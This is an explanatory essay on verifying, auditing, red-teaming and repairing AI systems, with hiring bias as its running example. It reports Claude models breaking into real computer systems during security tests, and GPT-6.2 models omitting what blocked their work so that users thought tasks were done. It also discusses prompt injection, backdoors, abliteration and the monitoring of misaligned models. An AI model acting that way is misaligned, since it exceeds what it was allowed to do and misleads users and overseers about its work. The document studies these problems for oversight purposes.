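Ordinary software was becoming easier to guarantee while researchers were finding new reasons to distrust tests of models. *Fuzzing* tests a program by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and checking for crashes. It can find bugs but can't show that none remain. *Formal verification* can rule out a whole class of bugs with a mathematical proof that a computer checks. It used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software.

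Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, used the model Claude to write such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The work took a few weeks. The proofs cover 239 fuzzing tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For each test, Claude proved that the compiled program would finish without a crash or memory error on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, which is more inputs than testing could ever try.

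The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian-language article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Like a web-scale corpus, that is more than anyone will read, but this hardly matters for proofs because, as Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, a small program checks every step and rejects any invalid proof. A model that hallucinates while writing a proof only has to try again. Nobody has a comparable program for deciding whether a web page is safe to train on.

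A valid proof guarantees only the statement it proves. The 123 libraries could still contain other bugs, and the results assume a particular type of processor, a simplified version of the Linux operating system and a fixed amount of memory. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and correctly describing the environment the program runs in.

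### What can anyone prove about a model?

Deciding what to prove is much harder for a language model than for an ordinary program. The claim that a program finishes without a memory error has an exact meaning, but the claim that a model never obeys an instruction hidden in an email does not, because whether a sentence counts as an instruction depends on its context. A narrower claim can be exact, for example that no email of up to 1,000 words makes the model produce the command for sending a message. Proving it would require accounting for how the model's billions of parameters process every such email. Researchers have proved exact claims about much smaller neural networks, such as that no slight change to one particular picture will alter its label, but a claim about every email covers a much wider range of inputs.

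The narrower claim may also be false. Claude found and patched bugs in some of the libraries, which removed an obstacle to the proof. A developer who finds an email that fools a model cannot correct the model as precisely before trying again.

The software around the model is easier to reason about. An engineer can treat the model as a component that might produce any text, and prove that the email program never sends a message unless the user presses a button. The proof holds whether the model misbehaves because of a stranger's email or a backdoor from poisoned training data. The program that enforces the rule relies on an operating system, which researchers are also trying to verify. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) presents a framework for using AI agents to verify the core of a small operating system, including how it manages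 memory and privileges on the processor.

Such guarantees cover what a system can do, but not whether the model's judgement is sound. In the recruiter's case, ordinary software can stop the model from sending email, opening other applicants' files or changing their scores. But it can't stop a sentence in a CV from influencing that CV's score, because the model has to read the CV to score it. The rule about privileges, if applied strictly, would forbid the model to score CVs at all, since applicants have no right to set their own scores. A recruiter who uses the model anyway relies either on its resistance to prompt injection, which nobody can yet prove, or on a person who also reads the CVs.

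## Who is able to find the failures?

A recruiter who reads some of the CVs a model has scored will catch some of its mistakes. But the recruiter can't see what data the model was trained on, how it scores applicants at other companies, or what happens to the people who are rejected. Other people and organisations can see some of these things, though nobody can see them all.

### What each party can see

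Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault in the health-care algorithm because they had both its data and the patients' medical records. With a foundation model, this evidence is usually divided among several parties. The table describes a typical case, in which an employer screens job applicants with another company's model.

| Party | Training data and internals | Records of use | Purpose and setting | Harm |
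|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has both, but can't read all the data | Requests sent to its own servers | Only what the requests reveal | Rarely sees it |
| Deployer | Internals only, and only if the model is open-weight | Its own applicants | Knows both well | Sees complaints, but not what happens to rejected applicants |
| Outside researchers | Published corpora and open-weight models | Whatever a company agrees to share | Have to imitate them | Can survey the people affected |
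| Affected people | Neither | Their own case at most | Their own side of it | Experience it directly |
| Public bodies | Whatever companies volunteer or the law lets them demand | The same | The same | Complaints and investigations |

The people a system harms often know only that something went wrong. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says that companies using Workday's software passed him over for more than 100 positions because of his race, age and disability (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). An applicant can't compare his own rejections with the results of similar people. Even an explanation may not help him. In Karvonen and Marks' experiment, the reasons Claude gave seemed sound until the researchers compared paired applications.

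### A hiring tool that passes on average

Someone with records from many employers can find patterns that no applicant or single employer could. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained 4.2 million job applications that one vendor, pymetrics, screened between December 2018 and December 2022. About 3.4 million people applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, and a model then either recommended them or didn't. Pymetrics trained each model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random people in its database.

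These models were narrow systems, not foundation models, but the employers depended on a shared supplier in much the same way. The models also seemed to pass the usual test. Across all positions, they recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a selection-rate ratio of 0.90, well above the 0.80 that the EEOC's rule requires. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar result.

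But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did the same, 10.6% of positions fell below 0.80 for Black applicants by more than chance would explain. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions fell short, and these received 15% of all applications from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions as often as the most successful group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward. Dunham gives the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications. Among Black applicants, 31% applied to at least one of these positions.

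An average across jobs can hide a problem in one of them. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for a warehouse job, and the same numbers apply for a finance job. The tool recommends 70 Black and 50 White applicants for the warehouse job, and 30 Black and 50 White applicants for the finance job. Overall it recommends half of each group, a perfect ratio of 1.00, but for the finance job the ratio is 0.60. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, gave Dunham a similar example and said it was roughly what they had found. The published figures suggest a slightly different pattern. Only 0.5% of positions fell clearly short for White applicants, so the average seems mainly to have hidden a minority of bad positions among many acceptable ones.

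A low ratio doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, and the study didn't test whether the games predict how well someone will do a job. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 did, and they think the true number of affected applications is higher.

The study also found a harm that no single employer could have noticed. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the models' decisions were unrelated. Other researchers had earlier sent 83,000 invented applications to large US companies and found that total rejection was about as common as chance predicts. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because one vendor assessed everyone. They estimate that an applicant would have to apply to 25 positions, instead of 10, to cut the risk of rejection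 by every model below one in a thousand.

Other kinds of research would have missed much of this. Researchers who study one employer don't see how its rejected applicants fare elsewhere. Those who send fictitious applications see employers' replies but not how employers made their decisions. An auditor who inspects only the software doesn't see what happens to real applicants. Pymetrics had paid for such an inspection, in which outside researchers confirmed that it trained seven of its models under a constraint against unequal selection. Both that result and the later one can be true, because a model can meet a constraint on its training data and still fail it among the people who apply for a particular job.

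The study depended on unusual access. Pymetrics had no right to edit, restrict or veto the research, but the researchers signed non-disclosure agreements and lost access to the data at the end of 2025. Their results appeared in June 2026, three and a half years after the last applications in the data.

### What red-teaming can find

Researchers who have no records can still try to make a model fail. *Red-teaming*, a term from military exercises and computer security, is an organised attempt to do this to find the model's flaws. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) drew on 26 interviews and on observation at three public events, and found that most exercises follow the same routine. The organisers gather critical thinkers, give them access to the model and invite them to provoke bad behaviour, then analyse the results to correct the model and test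 later ones. The testers usually write prompts, though software can also generate them. In February 2022, Google DeepMind introduced a method in which one language model writes the test prompts.

Red-teaming can find flaws that a fixed test would miss, because testers can follow up on a suspicious answer. It works particularly well for security flaws, since testers do what an attacker would do, and a single success proves that an attack is possible. It works much less well for bias that appears only when answers are compared. Someone reading one answer at a time would almost certainly have missed the small preference for White names that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo. Testers also can recognise a false statement only if they know it is false or take the time to check it.

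The number of successful attacks is also a poor measure of how often a model fails in ordinary use, because testers choose prompts they expect to cause trouble. Estimating a failure rate requires a random sample of real requests, and outsiders need the company's logs to get one.

Red-teaming can't rule out a flaw. If testers check 3,000 randomly chosen requests and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate for such requests is below about one in 1,000. A service that handles a million requests a day could still fail about 1,000 times a day. This estimate also doesn't cover attackers, who won't choose requests at random, or a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know.

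Singh and colleagues think testing models with prompts is valuable but too narrow. Red teams in the military and in computer security also examine the people and procedures around a system, because many failures start there. One security specialist told them his job had been to tell clients they needed a risk assessment, rather than to attack models. At public events, people could test only finished systems and had no say in those still under development.

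Critics also say that red-teaming can become security theatre, which reassures the public without making anyone safer. This danger is greatest when a company chooses the testers, defines what counts as a failure, and announces only that the exercise took place. Singh and colleagues ask whose interests such exercises protect and who gets to define problematic behaviour. A company could answer much of the criticism by publishing which version people tested, for how long, what they found and what it changed as a result.

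### One flaw, many companies

Someone who finds a flaw without being invited to look for it may have nowhere safe to report it. Computer security once had the same problem. Singh and colleagues recount that companies used to be far more likely to threaten hackers than reward them. By the early 2010s, companies such as Google and Facebook had made it normal to pay outsiders for reporting bugs, an arrangement called a bug bounty.

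A group of 34 authors proposed a similar system for AI in a 2025 paper, *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Two of them summarise it in Longpre and Appel (2025), *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They write that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, and that others tell only one developer when several are affected. The group proposes these remedies:

- A standard flaw report would identify the system and the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name any policy it violates. If the flaw concerns a model's output, the report should also say how often the bad output appears.
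- Developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules. At present, a company's terms of use may forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, which testing can require.
- Developers would run flaw bounties that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. When Longpre and Appel wrote, companies that included AI in their bounties often paid only for security flaws.
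- A central organisation, the Disclosure Coordination Center, would receive reports and pass them to everyone affected.

The last proposal matters because a flaw in one model often affects many companies. Suppose a researcher finds a sentence that makes a chatbot ignore its safety rules. A bank and a hospital may have built products on the same model without telling the public which model they use, so the researcher can't know whom to warn. The same sentence may also work on models from other developers, since similar models often share weaknesses. A report to the first developer would reach none of these organisations, while publishing the sentence would reveal it to attackers before anyone had responded.

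In ordinary software, researchers commonly keep a flaw secret until the supplier has a patch. This is harder to do when nobody can patch the flaw reliably. A coordination centre would need to decide how long to keep a successful prompt injection secret if a complete fix is unlikely. It would also have to separate serious problems from many reports of single false answers. Knowing how often each error occurs should help, because an error a model makes in 1 of 200 attempts calls for a different response from one it makes every time.

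By late 2026, Anthropic had opened its internal systems to an outside evaluator, which goes further than anything on this list. But the company chose that evaluator, whereas the proposal is meant to serve anyone who finds a flaw.

### Audits that go out of date

A flaw report or an audit describes a model at a particular time, and the developer can change the model afterwards. To see how much this matters, Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran the same audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Models from five providers received descriptions of start-ups and decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, the description stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The names suggested different genders and origins, and the universities were either elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) or less prestigious ones in the same countries.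 The study used 248,400 requests in all.

Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available a year later under the same name and through the same service. Its answers had changed, even though the instructions and descriptions were exactly the same in both years. In 2025 it gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders, and in 2026 it gave them €12,966 more. In 2025 it also favored founders with French names by about 0.3 standard deviations, but by 2026 that advantage had disappeared.

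The evidence for this change is weaker than one might expect from 10,800 answers, because GPT-4.1's answers in these two rounds concerned only 36 names, and answers about the same name tend to be similar. When Facchini allowed for this and for the number of comparisons, no single change was statistically significant. The nine measured effects together did differ between the years, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 0.5% of the time. The 2025 records also don't include the provider's label for the model that answered, so the code that sent the requests is the basis for treating the model as the same in both years.

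Facchini repeated each run only once, so it is also hard to know how much a model varies between runs. GPT-4.1's preference for elite universities barely changed in the five weeks after the second round. Over the same period, Claude Fable 5.1's preference grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, although its name and label hadn't changed.

The preference for founders from elite universities did last, appearing with every model in all 16 runs of the original start-up description. Education isn't a protected characteristic and an investor might defend this preference, but its persistence suggests that auditors can still use an old audit to identify a bias, although the bias's size and where it appears may have changed. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave the elite founders it funded about €30,400 more than the other founders it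 funded. In its successor, the gap in funding decisions was 33 points and the gap in amounts was €9,400. An auditor who checked only the amounts paid to funded founders would have reported an improvement.

Deployers may get little warning before a provider withdraws a model. Facchini compared the notice that companies promise in their documentation with what happened to models in the study:

| Company | Notice promised for standard models | Notice given |
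|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still in service |
| Together AI, which hosts DeepSeek's models | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date of DeepSeek-V3.1 is documented |
| Google | None | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

These periods are all shorter than the year for which New York City accepts an audit of a hiring tool. The companies can edit the documents containing these promises at any time, and none of the contracts Facchini read guarantees that a particular model will stay the same.

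Smaller changes may come with no date. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog on its website, but a deployer who looked only at the model's responses would not have known.

A deployer that buys access through a reseller may not be getting the model it asked for. *KBF* (2026) presents a way to identify a model from the limits of its knowledge, and reports a check of 42 services on eleven reseller platforms. Twelve of the services didn't match the model they were supposed to provide, and ten of those claimed to offer Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive models in the check. An audit of the real Claude would not help the customers of such a service.

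Facchini recommends auditing successive models from a provider, recording the exact version behind every answer, and repeating an audit whenever the provider announces a change. A version record would not have revealed the shift in Claude Fable 5.1, because the label stayed the same. A deployer would have to repeat a fixed set of paired tests on its own schedule to detect a change like that. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers is less exposed to this problem, because it decides when the model changes.

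### What inside access changes

People testing a model from outside cannot see some failures. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on contractors' conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A researcher testing the public chatbot would have had no reason to suspect this. It became public because Anthropic disclosed it in its August 2026 Risk Report.

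Reviews of the same report by METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI, show how much an outside review depends on the terms of access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. They had the internal version of the report but no other inside information, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

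Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Even their limited access let them see examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

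Two weeks later, METR had much more information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), because this time Anthropic shared extensive private data as well as the internal report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so we can't attribute their different findings to access alone. Anthropic could still remove private information from the second review, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the missing information.

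An outside reviewer can also prompt a company to improve its case. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review alongside the original to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of the AI agents that developers use internally.

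The access has since become closer to an employee's. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, according to a Japanese news article, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic also gave them company computers and workspace, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. The arrangement gives a few people a very good view of one developer, but it doesn't show them what happens at the hospitals and employers that use the developer's models.

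Complete access to the records doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a failure in them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company had found the incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some transcripts, which staff discovered in August while collecting material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

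Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That result relies on Claude's judgement of its own behaviour and that of related models, because no team of people could have read so many transcripts.

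## Who is able to fix them?

The maker of the health-care algorithm could repair it because one company controlled the label, the training and the finished product. An employer that finds bias in its hiring software usually controls much less. It may have bought the software from a supplier, which may have built it on another company's model.

### Five places to make a repair

People can repair a system built on a foundation model by changing the model's training data or parameters, or by changing the instructions and filters that software applies to each request. Changes to the training data or parameters reach the most users, but they are slow and can cause problems in uses that had none. Instructions and filters are quicker to change and affect fewer people.

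| Place | Who controls it | How far a repair reaches | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Models trained afterwards, and every product built on them | Useful knowledge, or the share of text from some groups |
| Model parameters | Developer, or anyone with a copy of an open-weight model | Every product that adopts the new version | Abilities and behaviour in unrelated uses |
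| Built-in instructions and filters | Developer in its own services, deployer in its own product | Only the service or product that includes them | Harmless requests, which the model may refuse, or decisions that swing too far the other way |
| Surrounding product | Deployer or its software supplier | Every customer of that product | Features that users want, such as automatic replies |
| Human decision | Deployer | Only the cases a person reviews | The savings in time and money, and the reviewer may be biased too |

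### One biased ranking

Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, and the supplier built that software on a commercial model. A thousand people apply for an accounting job, and the software passes the top 50 to a recruiter. The employer submits the same CVs again with only the names and pronouns changed, and finds that a CV ranks 30 places lower on average when it has a man's name.

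The recruiter can overrule the ranking immediately, but if she reads only the 50 CVs she receives, she won't see the men who should have been among them. Reading the top 100 would recover most of those who narrowly missed the cut. Reading all 1,000 at five minutes each would take 83 hours, and the employer bought the software to avoid that work. The model's explanations may not help her either, because a biased decision can come with reasons that look sound.

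The supplier can change the product so that the model never receives names or pronouns. This change would apply to all its customers, but other details, such as membership of a women's sports club, can still reveal an applicant's sex. The supplier could also correct the model's scores with a small separate classifier, as Xian and colleagues did, if it has suitable past applications and the law allows the correction.

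Either the supplier or the employer may be able to instruct the model to ignore sex. This takes minutes, but such instructions are unreliable.

If the gap persists, much of the cause probably lies in the model, whose internals neither company can access. Editing a model's internal representations reduced similar gaps in open-weight models, but customers of a closed model can't do this. The supplier can only report the problem and hope for a better version.

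The developer can retrain the model but knows little about the case. It may see the requests that reach its servers, but not which applicants would have done the job well. It may also receive conflicting complaints. Suppose the model favours women by 4 percentage points with this supplier's prompts, and men by 3 points with a rival's. Retraining that shifted both gaps 4 points towards men would remove the bias for this supplier but widen the rival's gap to 7 points.

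Changing the training data would take longest, and this supplier's customers would benefit only once the developer had trained a new model on it.

It may not be clear who is at fault. The supplier can run the CVs again without its own instructions, and if the gap disappears, those instructions contributed to it. But a bias can also arise from the combination of a model and a prompt. In that case, the developer may be right that the model passed simpler tests, and the supplier may also be right that it wrote nothing discriminatory.

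A good contract gives the deployer more influence. For systems that public bodies buy, Ragnedda and Ruiu want contracts to guarantee access to documentation, records of changes, incident reports and independent testing. They also want them to specify whether the buyer can change provider, or shut the system down, without losing essential data or services. A private employer could ask for the same terms, though a small one may not get them. A buyer that changes provider has to repeat the tests, because the new model may have its own biases.

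### A repair outside the model

Even a company that controls both the model and the product may choose to repair the product. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, according to its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In two tests, the new models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra not to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user could believe a task was complete when it wasn't. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, and reports that they substantially reduce these omissions.

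This was a sensible repair, since it took effect without retraining the models and did not affect their other abilities. But the instructions are part of Codex, so a company that builds its own agent on the same models has to write and test its own instructions, and it may not know that it needs to. The tendency to leave things out also remains in the models, so a future change to the instructions could bring the omissions back.

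A developer can also decide not to release a model. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Withholding a model protects every potential user, but the developer has to find the faults before release.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

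A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once, as Google did when it redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to a newer model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, and a website can remove the old one, but neither step changes the copies people have already downloaded. Ordinary software has a similar problem with users who don't install patches, but many programs check for updates automatically, which a model's parameter files can't do on their own.

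Flaws in a model are harder to fix once others have adapted it. Suppose 500 groups adapt a model before anyone discovers that it has a backdoor. Correcting the original doesn't correct the adapted versions. Each group would have to repeat its training on the corrected model or try to remove the backdoor from its adapted version, and some groups will have stopped maintaining theirs.

In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration of 9 November 2026, developers promise ways to shut down model operations "within their control", which leaves out downloaded copies (text published by the Dutch government as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They also acknowledge the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, for example by *abliteration*, which deletes the internal signals that make a model refuse requests, but the declaration doesn't commit anyone to a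 particular way of preventing this.

But open access also lets outsiders make repairs that customers of a closed model can't. The employer in the example could edit an open-weight model's representations or train it further on accounting applications, then use the repaired version for as long as it worked and share it with other employers. Making such repairs takes expertise that many employers lack, and an employer that runs its own copy has to install the developer's later corrections itself.

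### Who has to act?

Most current laws and agreements on AI require companies to test their systems or disclose information about them, but few require companies to fix them. The clearest exception is the European Union's AI Act, which classifies AI used in hiring as high-risk. Under Article 20, if a high-risk system breaks the Act's rules, its *provider* (the company that puts it on the market under its own name) must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

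Under Article 26, deployers must monitor how a high-risk system works and assign competent people to oversee it. If they have reason to think it poses a risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities, but they don't have to repair it.

None of this applies to hiring systems yet. The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The amendment also widened the legal grounds for processing personal data to detect bias, as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This should make some repairs easier, because a company can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them.

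In the accounting example, the provider would normally be the software supplier, which can't change the model. The Act separately requires the developer to give technical information to companies that build on its model and, if the model is among the most powerful, to assess and reduce "systemic" risks (risks of large-scale harm). One employer's unfair ranking would be very unlikely to qualify. The supplier would therefore have to repair its own product or withdraw it. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool can become the provider under Article 25, and would then have to correct a system it mostly can't change.

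The Act also requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that this assessment must include arrangements for mitigation and redress. The requirement mainly applies to public bodies, companies that provide public services, lenders and some insurers, so most private employers won't have to do an assessment.

New York City's hiring-audit law, passed in 2021, lets employers use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The law sets no pass mark and doesn't require employers to change a tool that does badly, although the results might help an applicant sue under other laws. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, says in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that the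 law appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do.

California has gone further in requiring human decisions. Its No Robo Bosses Act, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from leaving firing or discipline to AI alone. According to Lau and colleagues, this rule does not cover hiring. Two other California laws from the same month address testing by setting up ways to certify independent AI evaluators and register auditors.

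President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for an internal team and an independent board committee to ensure that each company fixes the problems it identifies. An outside auditor or evaluator is to check whether the company's controls work.

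However, the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The risks Mascellino lists concern cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems, so the accord is unlikely to help people when hiring software ranks them unfairly.

Avani Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what makes one independent. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls and limit what that firm examines. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but she is right about the omission. A problem outside the audit's scope may never reach the board committee, and so may go unfixed.

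Under the Paris Call, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation where appropriate. They also promise shutdown mechanisms, which are the closest the declaration comes to a duty to repair. The French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks effective means of enforcement, and Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that it sets no shared limits on risk. Government.nl lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

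### Proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would cover only developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. By the usual estimate, that is over 4,000 times the computation O'Brien and colleagues used to train each of their filtered models. Both the employer and the supplier in the example would fall far below that threshold.

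The bill originally would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These subjects suggest that the bill is more about testing and disclosure than repair. On 19 November 2026, one of its sponsors published a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws survive, as Broadband Breakfast reports in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full revised text had not been published ten days later.

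Senate negotiators have considered stronger measures. A September draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The threat of a block would give developers a strong reason to fix their models before release. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could remove protections that cover deployers. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

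The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress, but it is still unclear what kind of AI law they will pursue. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think states may act sooner than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### Who should be responsible?

One advantage of making developers responsible is that a single repair to a model can help applicants at thousands of employers. Few of those employers could find the fault themselves, and none could correct it in a closed model. A developer that has to pay for the harm its models cause also has more reason to look for faults before release.

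The best objection is that a developer can't foresee every use. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is difficult to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system in different settings. A developer held responsible for every use might ban customers from using its models for hiring, which would return the responsibility to any employer that ignored the ban. Or it might train its models to treat groups alike in every situation, including medical ones where a patient's sex matters.

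Deployers are a natural choice because they decide to use the system, know what the job requires and can stop using it at any time. US discrimination law already holds employers responsible for how they select staff, whether or not they use software. An employer that could blame its supplier would have little reason to test what it buys.

But an employer may be unable to correct the cause, or even detect the problem from its own records. Suppose 20 men and 20 women apply for a job and the software picks five of them for interview. The closest possible split is three to two, which gives a selection-rate ratio of 0.67 and fails the 80% rule even if the software is fair. The employer could instead run paired tests on invented CVs, but these wouldn't show which applicants the same model rejects at every other company.

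Sharing the duty to fix biases fits the way control is divided. The AI Act assigns different tasks to providers and deployers, and the Paris Call affirms that everyone involved is responsible according to their role. But each company may blame another, especially when a bias arises from the model and the prompt together. The Paris Call's signatories recognise the need for laws that clarify who is accountable, but only for "large-scale damages", which do not include a lost job interview.

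One option is to let the applicant claim against any of the companies and leave them to divide the cost. A US federal judge took a small step in this direction in 2024 by allowing Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday to proceed on the theory that the software company had acted as the employers' agent. Extending this approach to model developers would be hard on those that release open-weight models, because they could have to pay for a stranger's use of an altered copy they can neither see nor withdraw.

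A shared duty works better if it specifies what each company must do, and each company can be given only duties it is able to carry out. The deployer can test the system on its own task and stop using it if it fails. The supplier can correct the product, and the developer can disclose known faults, announce changes and respond to reports.

The applicant also needs a quick remedy. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to check that people can challenge a decision, reach a responsible human being and have mistakes corrected promptly. A developer might take months to retrain a model, and by then the accounting job will have gone to someone else. Only the employer can put a wrongly rejected applicant back on the list while the job is still open.
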